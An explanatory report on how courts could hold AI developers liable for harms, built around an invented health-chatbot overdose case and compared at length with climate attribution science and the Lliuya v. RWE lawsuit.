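# Tracing AI harms to the developers responsible for them

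## What has to be proved to hold a developer liable

A person injured by an AI system can sue the companies behind it for compensation. In the United States and England, such a claim usually falls under tort law, which makes people and companies pay for harm they wrongfully cause to others, even if they have no contract with them. Continental European countries have similar rules in their civil codes. The claimant (the person who sues) normally has to prove the case, so the defendant can win because of a gap in the evidence.

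Courts are mostly applying long-standing rules to AI. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) finds that ordinary negligence, meaning liability for carelessness, is the only kind of tort liability that clearly covers AI developers under current American law. English lawyers have reached a similar view. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that explains how English law treats new technology, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. Whittaker, a member of the Taskforce's expert group, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* (2026) that the statement concludes that contract, negligence and related doctrines can deal with AI, although very few such cases have reached the courts.

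### The companies behind one answer

An AI model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. It does this using a vast array of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set by training rather than written by hand. During training, a program feeds the model a piece of text, compares the word the model predicts next with the word that really follows, and adjusts the numbers slightly. It repeats this over much of the text on the internet. This matters in court because an expert can often find the faulty line of code in ordinary software, but a trained model usually has no such line.

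Several parties may contribute to the harm. A compute provider rents out computing power for training; Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle dominate that market. The base developer trains the original model. A modifier changes it, most often by fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples to add a skill or suppress a behaviour. A deployer offers the model to users in a product or runs it in its own business, and sets the model's standing instructions and on-screen warnings. The user types the question. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) also lists data providers, hosting suppliers and brokers. One company often fills several roles. OpenAI, for example, trains its models and runs ChatGPT.

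How the base developer releases the model affects what anyone can prove later. If the model stays on the developer's servers and customers reach it through a website or a programming interface, the developer can log each request, watch for misuse and cut off access. If the developer publishes the weights, making the model open-weight, anyone can download it, run it privately and fine-tune it to remove its safeguards. The developer then has no control over the copies and no record of what people do with them.

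The running example is an invented case. Company A trains a general-purpose base model on rented computers. Company B fine-tunes it on medical texts. Company C offers B's version to the public as a health chatbot. A user asks the chatbot how much of a medicine to take. The chatbot gives a dose that is too high, and the user takes it and falls ill. The user's medical bills and lost earnings come to $100,000.

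### Four questions

Before A, B or C pays anything, the user's lawyers have four questions to answer:

1. Did an AI output or action lead to the injury?
2. Which model produced it?
3. Who made that model?
4. What share of the loss belongs to each party?

A saved copy of the conversation would be strong evidence of what advice the user received. C's server records may show which version of the model was running that day. Finding the makers can take more work, since C may have dealt only with B, and the user can't identify A from the name on C's website.

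In some cases, a model's role in the harm is much harder to prove. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a criminal who uses an open-weight model in a cyberattack. The victims can see the damage, but they will often struggle to show that this particular model played any part, because no company logged its use. Ramakrishnan adds that this difficulty gives developers a perverse incentive to release model weights openly, which is the riskier form of release.

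Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, reduces the legal inquiry to three questions of attribution, causation and apportionment. Lawyers would ask them about every layer of an AI system, from the choice of what the model should optimise to the user's prompt. Attribution means deciding whether a deliberate choice counts as a given party's conduct, which requires that someone can identify the party. That identification may be missing when the model is a renamed copy of an open-weight model, so the list above includes separate questions about the model and its maker.

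### Carelessness, and liability without it

To win a negligence claim, the user must show that a company owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty, and that the breach caused the injury.

Duty is easy to prove here. An analysis in Lawfare explains that American law imposes a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people's bodies or property. A company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, so A can owe it to a user who has never heard of A. The duty is much narrower for purely financial or emotional harm. If C's chatbot had instead given bad investment advice that lost the user the same $100,000, a negligence claim could have failed at this first step.

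Breach means falling short of reasonable care. Judges in California instruct juries to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation. For an AI company, that could mean testing the model for dangerous medical answers, fixing the ones it finds, or keeping the model out of health products. Legal scholars disagree about whether the opacity of AI models prevents courts from answering this question. Hilbert argues that claimants have less information than developers, and need expertise, money and perhaps access to proprietary systems to show what the company should have done differently. Ramakrishnan thinks scholars have overstated the problem, since courts already judge car makers by their policies, release decisions and overall accident rates, and judge employers without studying their employees' brains. The early lawsuits lend this view some support. In the AI cases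 Ramakrishnan examined, developers argued that they had taken reasonable precautions, and none argued that the model's behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

A company's exposure to liability depends on its place in the chain. On Whittaker's account of the English statement, the developer of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, while the developer of a general-purpose model is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for uses that it could not foresee or that others did not test enough. C built a product for health questions, so it could hardly claim that a question about dosage was unforeseeable. A has a better argument, but it is imperfect because a company that releases a general-purpose chatbot model can expect people to ask it about medicines.

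Under strict liability in American tort law, a court ignores how much care the defendant took, according to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025). Courts use the rule mainly for abnormally dangerous activities and for many claims about defective products. **The plaintiff must still prove causation.** Even if A were strictly liable for every flaw in its model, the user would have to show that the answer came from A's model and that it led to the illness. The victims of the cyberattack would lack the same records whether or not they had to prove carelessness.

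Product liability, the law on defective products, is also less strict than its reputation. It covers manufacturing defects, where one item departs from its intended design, as well as defects in the design itself and failures to warn. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), American courts adopted strict product liability in the mid-twentieth century because injured people struggled to prove negligence, but claims about designs and warnings have since moved back towards requiring proof of fault. The claimant has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed or that the warning was inadequate. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* traces the change for design defects to guidance that the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers and judges, issued in 1998. Bad advice from a trained model looks more like a design defect than a manufacturing defect,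 so the user would probably end up arguing about what A, B or C should have done differently, much as in a negligence case.

The law is also unsettled on whether an AI model is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the first major American tort suit over a chatbot of this kind, a federal trial court in Florida treated the chatbot as a product, and the parties later agreed to settle. American courts have disagreed about whether other software is a product. In England, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 currently covers AI only when it is built into a physical object such as a robot, so it probably would not cover C's chatbot. The Law Commission, which reviews English law, plans to look at the question.

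### Causation

Lawyers distinguish between factual and legal causation. Factual causation concerns whether the defendant's conduct brought about the harm, and legal causation concerns whether it is appropriate to hold the defendant liable for it.

Courts usually test factual causation by asking whether the injury would still have happened without the defendant's conduct (the but-for test). If the user would have found the same wrong dose on a website and taken it anyway, C's chatbot was not a but-for cause of the injury.

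In negligence, the user must also prove that the careless part of the developer's conduct caused the injury. Suppose A skipped a round of medical safety tests. Besides proving that A's model gave the bad answer, the user must show that if A had run the tests, it would have held the model back or added safeguards that would have stopped this answer. That can be difficult when nobody can trace the answer through the model's parameters. Courts have often required less proof in comparable situations.

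An injury can have more than one but-for cause. If A's model tends to invent figures and C left out a filter that would have caught this one, removing either fault prevents the harm, so both faults are but-for causes. But the test can also give odd results when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. Suppose A's training text and B's medical texts contained the same wrong dose, and either alone would have produced the answer. Removing one leaves the answer unchanged, so on a strict reading neither company caused the illness. Courts have developed alternatives to the test for such cases.

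After the factual link is proved, legal causation limits how far responsibility extends, and that limit depends largely on whether the harm was foreseeable. According to Whittaker's summary of English law, developers and deployers are unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses their AI, unless the AI was obviously dangerous, but they are likely to be liable for harm from AI acting autonomously unless that harm was unforeseeable.

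Courts in drug and chemical cases also distinguish general causation, which means that a product or exposure can cause this type of injury, from specific causation, which means that it caused this claimant's injury. Doctors can say whether an overdose of the medicine can cause the user's illness, but deciding whether the overdose or the condition the user was treating caused it here depends on the user's own history. Specific causation is also an issue in suits over suicides. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a California case about a teenager's death, OpenAI alleged in its answer to the complaint that the teenager already had a mental illness.

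### How sure the court must be

Each of these facts must meet a standard of proof. In American and English civil cases, the court must find that a fact is more likely true than false, which means a probability above 50%. German law sets no numerical threshold. Under Section 286 of the German Code of Civil Procedure, judges decide whether they are personally convinced that the fact is true, which lawyers understand to require clearly more than a balance of probabilities but less than absolute certainty. Other continental systems take a similar approach.

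*Constructing the causal chain* (Walker-Crawford, Petkov and colleagues, 2026), a guide to climate litigation, compares these standards with those used in science. Many disciplines call a finding statistically significant only at a 95% confidence level, and both legal standards are lower than that. The guide says the standards differ because a court has to settle one dispute before the proceedings end, using the evidence available, whereas researchers build up reliable knowledge over time and can wait for more data.

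A 95% confidence level limits how often chance alone would produce an apparent effect. It is not a 95% probability that a given defendant caused a given injury. A small study might find that C's chatbot recommends excessive doses more often than a rival does, but fall short of statistical significance. A journal might reject it, but a judge could still weigh it alongside the saved conversation and the hospital records and find the user's account more likely than not. Even a large and highly significant study might not establish what happened to this one user.

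### Who pays, and how much

Suppose the court finds company A 20% responsible, B 30% and C 50%, and C is bankrupt. Under several liability each company pays only its own share, so the user collects $20,000 from A, $30,000 from B and nothing from C. Under joint and several liability the user can collect the whole $100,000 from A. A must then try to recover the other shares from B and C. If it gets $30,000 from B and nothing from C, it has paid $70,000 when its own share was $20,000. Hilbert notes that joint and several liability traditionally applies where several parties together produce a harm that nobody can cleanly divide.

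A defendant's right to recover from the others is called contribution, and it can matter even when only one party faces the claimant. The law firm Mills & Reeve describes an example from the English statement in which a National Health Service trust cannot escape liability to a patient by blaming the developer of a faulty diagnostic tool, but may seek a contribution from that developer afterwards. Companies in the supply chain can also agree in advance, by contract, how to divide losses.

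The user may also bear part of the loss. If the packet carried a clear maximum dose and the user ignored it, a court might assign the user 10% of the fault and cut the award to $90,000. Some places bar the claim once the user's share of the fault reaches a threshold, and places that follow the old rule of contributory negligence bar it if the user was at fault at all. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), an experiment with mock jurors, tested whether people adjust the percentages to get around such cut-offs. One of its scenarios combined a 50% bar on the victim's claim with a 51% threshold for joint and several liability.

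Climate litigation is the closest large body of experience with these problems, because it also involves many contributors and a long causal chain, from a company's emissions through global warming to a local flood or heatwave. Claimants have brought more than 80 such cases against large emitters since 2015, and Walker-Crawford and colleagues report that none has yet succeeded on both the facts and the law. The comparison is limited because greenhouse gases from every source mix in the atmosphere, while an AI injury often begins with one identifiable output, such as a message that gave the user the wrong dose.

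## How climate science links one company's emissions to a loss

Once carbon dioxide from one company's oil is in the air, nobody can tell it apart from anyone else's. Climate scientists therefore work out how much the company added to the total, then estimate what difference that addition made. Walker-Crawford and colleagues divide the argument into three links, which connect the company to global warming, the warming to a hazard such as a heatwave, and the hazard to someone's loss.

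### Counting one company's emissions

International climate agreements mostly assign responsibility for greenhouse gases to countries. In *Tracing anthropogenic carbon dioxide and methane emissions to fossil fuel and cement*, Heede (2013) of the Climate Accountability Institute assigned the emissions to producers instead. Heede collected annual reports from libraries, filings with the American securities regulator and company histories, and recorded how much oil, gas, coal and cement each producer made each year. The oldest record dates from 1854.

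The basic calculation for fuels multiplies a company's production by an emission factor, the weight of carbon dioxide that a given amount of the fuel releases when it burns. Anthracite, a hard coal, is about 72% carbon, while lignite, a soft brown coal, is about 33%. When coal burns, each tonne of carbon combines with oxygen to form about 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide. This method therefore attributes about 2.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to a company that mined a million tonnes of anthracite, and about 1.2 million to one that mined the same amount of lignite.

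Heede then subtracted about 8% from the oil figures, because some oil becomes plastic, lubricant or road surfacing and never burns. He also added emissions from the companies' own operations, such as burning off unwanted gas and leaking methane. If one company had bought another, he counted the acquired company's past emissions as the buyer's.

Heede found that 90 producers accounted for 63% of the industrial carbon dioxide and methane released between 1751 and 2010. Chevron had the largest share of any company, at 3.52%. Heede's figures became the Carbon Majors database, which the nonprofit think tank InfluenceMap now runs and updates every year. InfluenceMap's *Carbon Majors 2024 Data Update* covers 178 producers, which account for 70% of the carbon dioxide released by fossil fuels and cement since 1750. Chevron's share on this measure, which leaves out methane, is 3.08%.

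Much of the research on company-level responsibility depends on a single source, the Carbon Majors database. InfluenceMap's *About Carbon Majors* describes it as the only global database of emissions by company. Two major studies from 2025 took their company figures from it: Callahan and Mankin's *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, and Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues' *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*. Heede is also a co-author of the heatwave study. If the database overstates Chevron's share of emissions, both studies repeat the error.

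Heede checked the totals against a separate estimate of global emissions, and they agreed to within about 3% for each fuel, relative to production. This supports the totals for the industry as a whole, but the check would not reveal emissions assigned to the wrong company. The figures also change between releases. InfluenceMap's *The Carbon Majors Database* (2024) traced 1,421 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases to 122 producers up to 2022. The later update covers more producers and two more years, which alone should have added nearly 70 billion tonnes, yet its total is only 15 billion higher. InfluenceMap must have revised some of the older figures downwards.

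A defendant could also point out that Greenpeace International helped to fund Heede's work. But he relied mostly on the companies' own published figures, and a company that disputes its total can produce better records. Heede expects most errors to understate the companies' emissions, because early production records are often missing.

A harder objection is that the producer may not be the right party to hold responsible. According to InfluenceMap, about 88% of the emissions in the database come from customers using what the companies sold. Most of Chevron's share, for example, comes from fuel that somebody else burned. Heede argues that producers grew wealthy from these fuels and have the money and skills to help deal with the consequences. But drivers and power stations chose to burn the fuel and benefited from doing so. Measurement can't settle this, because the same tonne could reasonably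 be attributed to the oil company, the power station or the country where the fuel was burned. The database does avoid counting a tonne twice among producers, because it leaves out crude oil that a company buys from others to refine. Assigning responsibility for AI harms involves a similar choice about how far company A should answer for what B, C and the user did with its model.

### From warming to a single event

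Heatwaves and floods happened long before anyone burned coal on a large scale, so a hot summer isn't by itself evidence against an oil company. According to Pall (2011), whether human-induced climate change caused a particular flood is an ill-posed question, because many untraceable factors may have contributed.

Allen (2003), in *Liability for climate change*, opened by asking whether it would ever be possible to sue anyone for damaging the climate. The approach that grew from this work looks at how much emissions changed the chance of the event. Researchers call it event attribution. Its basic measure is the fraction of attributable risk, or FAR, which the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) defines as follows (the IPCC is the United Nations body that assesses climate science):

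FAR = 1 − P0/P1

P1 is the probability of the event in the present climate, and P0 is its probability without human influence. Callahan and Mankin credit Allen with the example of a flood whose risk has tripled. Suppose a river used to flood a town once in 300 years on average and now floods it once in 100. P0/P1 is then one third, so FAR is two thirds. On Allen's reasoning, those who caused the warming would be liable for two thirds of the damage, each in proportion to its contribution. A company that caused 3% of the warming would owe 2% of the damage, or $2 million if the flood cost $100 million.

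Stott, Stone and Allen (2004), in *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003*, applied the idea to a real event. They chose an average summer temperature that a large part of continental Europe had exceeded only once since records began in 1851, in 2003. They used climate simulations to estimate the chance of exceeding it with and without human influence, and were more than 90% confident that human influence had at least doubled the risk. Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Attribution of singular weather events to climate change* gives a fourfold increase in risk, with a range of two to ten times. That corresponds to a FAR of 75%, with a range of 50% to 90%.

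The range is wide partly because nobody can observe a world without human influence. Slides from the University of Oxford mark P0 as the more uncertain of the two probabilities for this reason. Results also vary a lot between events. Pall's study of the autumn 2000 floods in England and Wales found that emissions had raised the risk by more than 20% in nine out of ten cases, and by more than 90% in two out of three. Increases of 20% and 90% correspond to FARs of only 17% and 47%.

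A more basic problem with using FAR to divide up damage is that a share of the risk isn't the same as a share of the harm. Suppose warming made a 40°C day ten times more likely in some city, so FAR is 90%. Without the warming, the same weather might have brought 39°C, which would still have killed many of the same people. Holding emitters responsible for 90% of the deaths would then be far too much. Callahan and Mankin similarly object that the effects of climate change on people often depend on how intense an event was, while FAR measures only how probable it was.

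### Removing one company from history

Callahan and Mankin set out to connect all three links by estimating how much the extreme heat caused by 111 fossil fuel companies cost the world economy between 1991 and 2020. In a leave-one-out comparison, they simulated history with everyone's emissions, simulated it again without one company's, and treated the difference in losses as that company's contribution.

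The researchers began with FaIR, a simplified climate model that runs quickly because it uses only a few equations and calculates only the planet's average temperature. They ran it with all greenhouse gas emissions up to 2020, then again without Chevron's. Because scientists don't know exactly how strongly the climate responds to emissions, the researchers repeated each run 1,001 times with different plausible settings. With all emissions included, the model put average warming in 2010–2019 at 1.05°C, close to the IPCC's best estimate of 1.07°C. Chevron's emissions accounted for about 0.025°C of the warming in 2020.

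Nobody is directly exposed to a change in the global average alone, as Allen and several co-authors had pointed out in 2007, so the next step was to turn global warming into local heat. Callahan and Mankin did this with a technique called pattern scaling. They used 80 simulations from eight much more detailed climate models to work out, for each state or province in the world, how much hotter the five hottest days of the year become for each degree of global warming. If those days become 1.5°C hotter per degree in a region, then Chevron's 0.025°C of global warming makes them about 0.04°C hotter there.

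The third step was to put a price on the heat. For this they used a damage function, a formula that converts a change in temperature into a change in economic growth. They had estimated it from records of regional economies between 1979 and 2016, by comparing growth in years with hotter and cooler extremes. The statistical method removed lasting differences between regions, such as geography, and shocks that hit the whole world in the same year. In simplified form, the effect of one extra degree on the five hottest days is:

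change in growth = β1 + β2 × T

T is the region's average annual temperature, and β1 and β2 are numbers estimated from the data. Because β2 is negative, extra heat does more damage in places that are already warm. In tropical regions, one more degree on the hottest days cuts growth that year by more than one percentage point. Regions with an average temperature below about 14°C lose almost nothing or gain slightly. The calculation also accounts for growth's tendency to rebound within two or three years, for example as farmers replant.

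Finally, they converted the lost growth into dollars and subtracted the losses without Chevron's emissions from the losses with them. They did this 10,000 times for each region, each time drawing one of the 1,001 climate runs, one of the 80 local heat patterns, one of 1,000 versions of the damage function and one of 250 estimates of regional income. The spread of the 10,000 results shows the combined uncertainty from all the steps.

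### What the calculation found

For Chevron, the central estimate was $1.98 trillion in losses, and 90% of the simulations fell between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion. For all 111 companies together, the estimate was $28 trillion, with a range of $12 trillion to $49 trillion. These figures are in 2020 dollars and cover only losses from extreme heat, not those from floods, droughts or rising seas.

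The separate results for the five largest emitters were:

| Company | Estimated losses, 1991–2020 |
|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco | $2.05 trillion |
| Gazprom | $2.00 trillion |
| Chevron | $1.98 trillion |
| ExxonMobil | $1.91 trillion |
| BP | $1.45 trillion |

The separate estimates for the five companies add up to $9.39 trillion. When Callahan and Mankin removed all five companies at once, the estimate was about $9 trillion. This close match matters if a court wants to divide damages among the companies. In other situations, removing contributors one at a time can produce shares that add up to far more or far less than the whole loss.

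Because the relationship is nearly linear, Callahan and Mankin could also give a general rate of about $834 billion in heat losses for each percentage point of the carbon dioxide and methane emitted between 1850 and 2020. A claimant can use this rate to estimate the losses linked to any company, country or industry before deciding whom to sue, without paying for a new study each time.

The estimated losses depend on the year the count starts. For an emitter responsible for 5% of the world's emissions, they come to $4.2 trillion if the count starts in 1850, $3.3 trillion if it starts in 1977 and $2.5 trillion if it starts in 1990. ExxonMobil made its first reported successful projection of global warming in 1977, and a scientific consensus on climate change was forming around 1990. Moving the start from 1850 to 1990 lowers the total by about 40%. In a negligence claim, where the harm has to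 be foreseeable, a defendant would argue for the latest possible date. Callahan and Mankin say that science can't determine which date to use, so lawyers, judges and juries have to choose it.

### How far to trust the loss figures

The damage function is probably the weakest part of the calculation. It estimates lost income from hot days using statistical patterns in economic data, whereas the link from emissions to global temperature rests on well-tested physics. The published ranges include uncertainty about the numbers in the formula, but not the possibility that a different kind of formula would describe the economy better.

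Callahan and Mankin had tried measuring extreme heat by the hottest day, week and month in earlier work. They chose the five hottest days partly because that measure showed the clearest economic effect. Choosing a measure for this reason can exaggerate the effect, although they report that the alternatives gave broadly similar results.

Missing data is a bigger concern, because many of the poorest and hottest regions have no continuous income records. Callahan and Mankin estimated incomes there from national figures and from each region's brightness at night in satellite images. They didn't use these estimates to fit the damage function, so it is applied to places that contributed little or no data to it, including some that suffer the most from heat.

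The simulation takes Chevron's emissions out of the air and ignores the fact that other companies would probably have sold some of the same oil if Chevron had never existed. Callahan and Mankin say that the missing emissions could equally represent a world in which Chevron produced the same fuel but prevented or removed the pollution. That partly addresses the problem, but a court would still have to decide which of these worlds to compare with the real one. Under the but-for test, that depends on which part of Chevron's conduct was wrongful, and selling oil may not be wrongful in itself. The calculation also leaves out the benefits of the energy, for which, as Callahan and Mankin note, customers have already paid the companies.

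The results become much less certain for a single event. Callahan and Mankin repeated the calculation for four well-known heatwaves, changing the temperatures only in the year of each one. They estimated Chevron's contribution to the losses as follows:

| Heatwave | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| India, 1998 | $1.9 billion | $0.31 billion to $4.68 billion |
| France, 2003 | $3 billion | $0.05 billion to $7.05 billion |
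| Russia, 2010 | $2.8 billion | a gain of $0.99 billion to a loss of $7.69 billion |
| United States, 2012 | $28.8 billion | $4 billion to $61 billion |

For Russia, the range includes zero economic damage from Chevron's emissions. Even the narrower ranges are for a whole country's economy, because the damage function gives the average response of many regions over many years.

A single claimant needs more specific evidence. Suppose a French farmer lost a crop in the 2003 heatwave, whose hottest days were about 0.11°C hotter because of the five largest emitters together. Their emissions weren't a but-for cause of the loss if the crop would also have died at a temperature 0.11°C lower, but they may have been if the crop was right at the limit of what it could survive. The study's results don't show which case applies, so the farmer would need evidence about the field, the crop and the weather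 that week. Callahan and Mankin accept that some claims, such as a town's spending on sea defences, need local cost estimates as well as global formulas.

### Heatwaves one at a time

Quilcaille and colleagues looked at many more individual events but didn't estimate what they cost. They started with 226 heatwaves between 2000 and 2023 from an international disaster database and dropped 13 that failed statistical checks. That left 213 heatwaves to study alongside the emissions of 180 fossil fuel and cement producers.

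For each heatwave, the researchers averaged the temperature over the affected area on the reported dates and looked up the same dates in other years. They then fitted a statistical curve for extreme temperatures that shifts as the planet warms. This let them estimate how likely the heatwave was in the climate of its own year and how likely it would have been in the climate of 1850–1900. They combined two sets of temperature records with results from up to ten climate models.

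Climate change had made all 213 heatwaves hotter and more likely. The typical heatwave in 2000–2009 was about 20 times more likely than it would have been in 1850–1900, and the typical one in 2010–2019 was about 200 times more likely. To estimate each producer's contribution, the researchers ran another simplified climate model with and without that producer's emissions. Together, the 180 producers accounted for about half of the increase in the heatwaves' intensity.

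Splitting the increase in probability among companies was harder, because probability doesn't rise in a straight line with emissions. Suppose a heatwave has a 1% chance of happening each year if neither of two identical companies emits, a 2% chance if one does and a 10% chance if both do. Together they add 9 percentage points. Removing one company from the world where both emit lowers the chance by 8 points, so if each company's share is measured this way, the shares add up to 16. Adding one company to the world where neither emits raises the chance by only 1 point, which gives shares that add up to 2. Quilcaille and colleagues calculated both figures for every producer and took the average. In this example, each company gets 4.5 points and the total is exactly 9. With 180 producers the match is only approximate, but only one heatwave, in Cyprus in 2022, had a mismatch large enough that they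 left it out.

A producer's emissions can make a heatwave much more likely while making it only slightly hotter. The emissions of the former Soviet Union, the largest producer in the study, were enough to make 53 of the heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely. Those of Elgaugol, the smallest, were enough to do this for 16. Carbon Brief's *Study links world's top oil and gas firms to 200 more intense* puts the number for Saudi Aramco at 51, but also reports that the company's emissions made the heatwaves only 0.04°C hotter on average.

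Both statements can be true because the figure of 10,000 is relative to a starting probability close to zero. Imagine a heatwave that had a 1 in 10 billion chance of happening each year before industrialisation and has a 1 in 50 chance now. A company whose emissions add one chance in a million makes the heatwave about 10,000 times more likely than it was before industrialisation, but is responsible for only 1/20,000 of the present chance. A lawyer could quote either number, but 1/20,000 is the better guide to the company's share.

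Estimates for very rare events are also uncertain. The central estimate is that climate change made 55 of the 213 heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely, but the 95% confidence interval for that count runs from 7 to 158. Scientific American reported that the uncertainty for individual companies also often remains high, because the most extreme heatwaves are so rare. The sample is also uneven, with only 9 of the original 226 heatwaves in Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean, mainly because those regions report fewer of them. Quilcaille, quoted by Gizmodo, said that a scientist can't assign legal responsibility for these events, but can say that each of these producers made heatwaves hotter and more likely.

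### Why this works for greenhouse gases

This kind of attribution depends on a unit that can be counted the same way for every company. Climate researchers can compare companies by tonnes of carbon dioxide alone, because a tonne from a Texan refinery warms the planet as much as a tonne from a Chinese power station. The computing power used to train an AI model can also be measured, but two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in how often they recommend a dangerous dose of medicine.

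A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on warming wherever it is emitted, because the gas mixes throughout the atmosphere. Other pollution from the same fuels is much harder to trace. Burning coal and oil also releases fine particles that offset about 10% of the fossil fuel industry's contribution to warming. Quilcaille and colleagues left these particles out of the company figures. The particles' effects are local or regional and depend on where someone burned the fuel and what filters they used, and the producer may have sold that fuel anywhere in the world.

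Attribution is also easier because the effects of different companies' emissions nearly add up. Global warming rises almost in proportion to total emissions, and heatwave temperatures rise almost in proportion to global warming. Quilcaille and colleagues say that dividing the effect on heatwaves among producers according to their shares of past emissions would therefore have produced similar results. They warn that this shortcut could fail for extreme rainfall, which may not respond as regularly.

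All of this depends on production data, which oil companies have published for decades. Heede could therefore reconstruct most of Chevron's production history from old annual reports, without access to the company's private files. The emission factors are also public.

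## What courts have accepted from climate attribution

When Walker-Crawford and colleagues reviewed the record in June 2026, none of the more than 80 compensation cases brought against large emitters since 2015 had succeeded on both the law and the facts, and later reports don't change that. US state and local governments have been suing fossil fuel companies for nine years, but none of their cases had reached trial by September, according to Climate Solutions News' *Supreme Court to Open Term With Climate Liability Case Against Exxon* (2026).

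Claimants have still persuaded judges in Germany, Switzerland and Belgium to reject objections that would have ended this kind of lawsuit. But those judges have said very little about whether attribution studies can prove that one company caused one person's loss.

### What a court decides at each stage

Suppose the user of the health chatbot sues company A, and A asks the court to throw the case out immediately. The judge usually assumes that everything the user alleges is true, without examining what happened, and asks whether the law would then make A pay. If it would, the claim is legally possible and can continue.

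The user will then need evidence, perhaps from a computer scientist who has run thousands of tests on A's model. An American judge can stop a jury from hearing an expert whose methods are unreliable. Letting the expert testify means only that the judge considers the methods reliable enough for the jury to hear. The jury then weighs the evidence from both sides to decide whether A's model caused the illness, and it may believe A's expert instead.

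An early win is easy to mistake for a final one, partly because lawyers use "admissible" in two ways. Admissible evidence is evidence that a court will consider. When a Swiss or Belgian court declares a claim admissible, it has agreed to hear it but may not have weighed any of the scientific evidence.

Walker-Crawford and colleagues report that judges find the IPCC's reports especially persuasive, and that companies have stopped disputing that greenhouse gas emissions warm the planet. But the IPCC publishes its main reports years apart and mostly describes broad trends, so its reports rarely cover a single house or harvest. For that evidence, claimants rely on individual studies, and companies focus their challenges on those studies.

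### Lliuya v. RWE: the legal argument

Saúl Luciano Lliuya is a farmer and mountain guide who owns a house in Huaraz, a city in the Peruvian Andes. Palcacocha, a lake about 25 km away, has grown as the glacier above it has melted. If the lake burst its banks, the flood could reach the city. In 2015 Lliuya sued RWE, Germany's largest greenhouse gas emitter, in Essen. He wanted RWE to pay a share of the cost of flood protection equal to its share of the world's industrial emissions. Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims* puts the amount at roughly €17,000.

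RWE's share, which was central to the claim, came from the Carbon Majors research. It fell by about a fifth during the case, from 0.47% when Lliuya sued to 0.38% by the final judgment. Columbia Law School attributes the drop to RWE's declining share of world emissions over those ten years, while Walker-Crawford and colleagues attribute it to updated data.

The Essen court dismissed the claim in 2016, partly because it found no causation. Lliuya appealed to the Higher Regional Court in Hamm, which indicated in 2017 that it disagreed with Essen's reasoning and began gathering evidence. Its judges visited Huaraz in 2022, held hearings on the evidence in 2025 and gave judgment on 28 May that year.

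Lliuya relied on Section 1004 of the German Civil Code, which lets property owners demand that someone stop interfering with their property. An owner who removes the interference can recover the cost from the person responsible. Unlike a negligence claim, a claim under this section doesn't require proof of carelessness.

The Hamm court first considered whether RWE would be liable if Lliuya's allegations were true. It applied the German version of the but-for test and held that, on his account, RWE's emissions were a necessary condition of the danger. Other emitters' contributions didn't change this, because German law recognises that several causes can produce a harm together.

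An English or American judge might find that harder to accept. Without RWE's 0.38% of emissions, the lake would be almost as full as it is now, so the danger would probably still exist. Lliuya helped his case by asking RWE to pay only in proportion to its emissions, as it would under several liability. Walker-Crawford and colleagues say that scholars disagree about whether any single emitter can satisfy a strict but-for test, and that courts have reached different conclusions.

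German law also excludes harm that results only from an extraordinary chain of events. RWE argued that it couldn't have known what its emissions would do. The court held that a well-informed company in its position could have recognised the danger from the mid-1960s. It pointed to early evidence such as Charles Keeling's measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide, which he began publishing around 1958. It said a company of RWE's size has to keep up with international scientific conferences and research.

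Such an early date favours claimants, because counting from the mid-1960s would keep more than three quarters of the losses Callahan and Mankin calculated. If a court applied the same standard of knowledge to AI, company A would struggle to argue that it hadn't noticed published research on models inventing medical facts.

RWE objected that its 0.38% share was too small to matter. The court replied that it had to compare each contribution with the others. According to Lexxion's *C2LI Litigation Brief #2/2025* (2025), the court noted that no single emitter accounts for more than 3.6% of the total, so RWE's share is about a tenth of the largest. RWE also warned that such claims would overwhelm the courts. To show that ordinary people needn't fear being sued, the court calculated that an average German is responsible for 0.0000000628% of climate change, which makes RWE's share about six million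 times larger. The court's comparison works well at these extremes, but it doesn't give a clear cut-off for the many companies in between.

RWE's stronger argument was that the German state had authorised its power stations, so it would be contradictory to make the company pay for running them. The court answered that Section 1004 protects property from harmful results even when the activity causing them is lawful, and that a permit doesn't oblige people elsewhere to put up with serious damage. That answer depends heavily on the type of claim, because in a negligence case a company could still cite its permits as evidence that it behaved reasonably.

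RWE also cited an earlier German case in which forest owners had failed to win compensation for damage from acid rain. The Hamm court held that climate change was different, that the law did not reserve the subject for politicians, and that Lliuya did not have to sue the largest emitter first. RWE argued that he had bought the house knowing the risk, but the court found this unconvincing because he had done nothing to create the danger.

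In these answers, which fill more than 50 pages, the court rejected most of the arguments that other emitters are likely to raise. But RWE won the case, so the court's statements about liability didn't decide the result. They also don't bind other German courts or foreign ones.

### Lliuya v. RWE: why the claim failed

To win, Lliuya still had to prove that a flood seriously threatened his house. The court looked 30 years ahead because it considered longer periods too speculative. Its own experts estimated the chance of a flood threatening the house in that time at about 1%, or roughly 1 in 3,000 in any one year. The court accepted the estimate, called the feared damage "highly unlikely" and dismissed the claim.

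The judges were already convinced of that 1% probability, so stronger evidence for it would not have won Lliuya the case. Section 1004 separately requires the danger itself to be serious enough. The court said that the necessary probability depends on how bad the damage would be, but it found 1% too low even for the partial destruction of a home.

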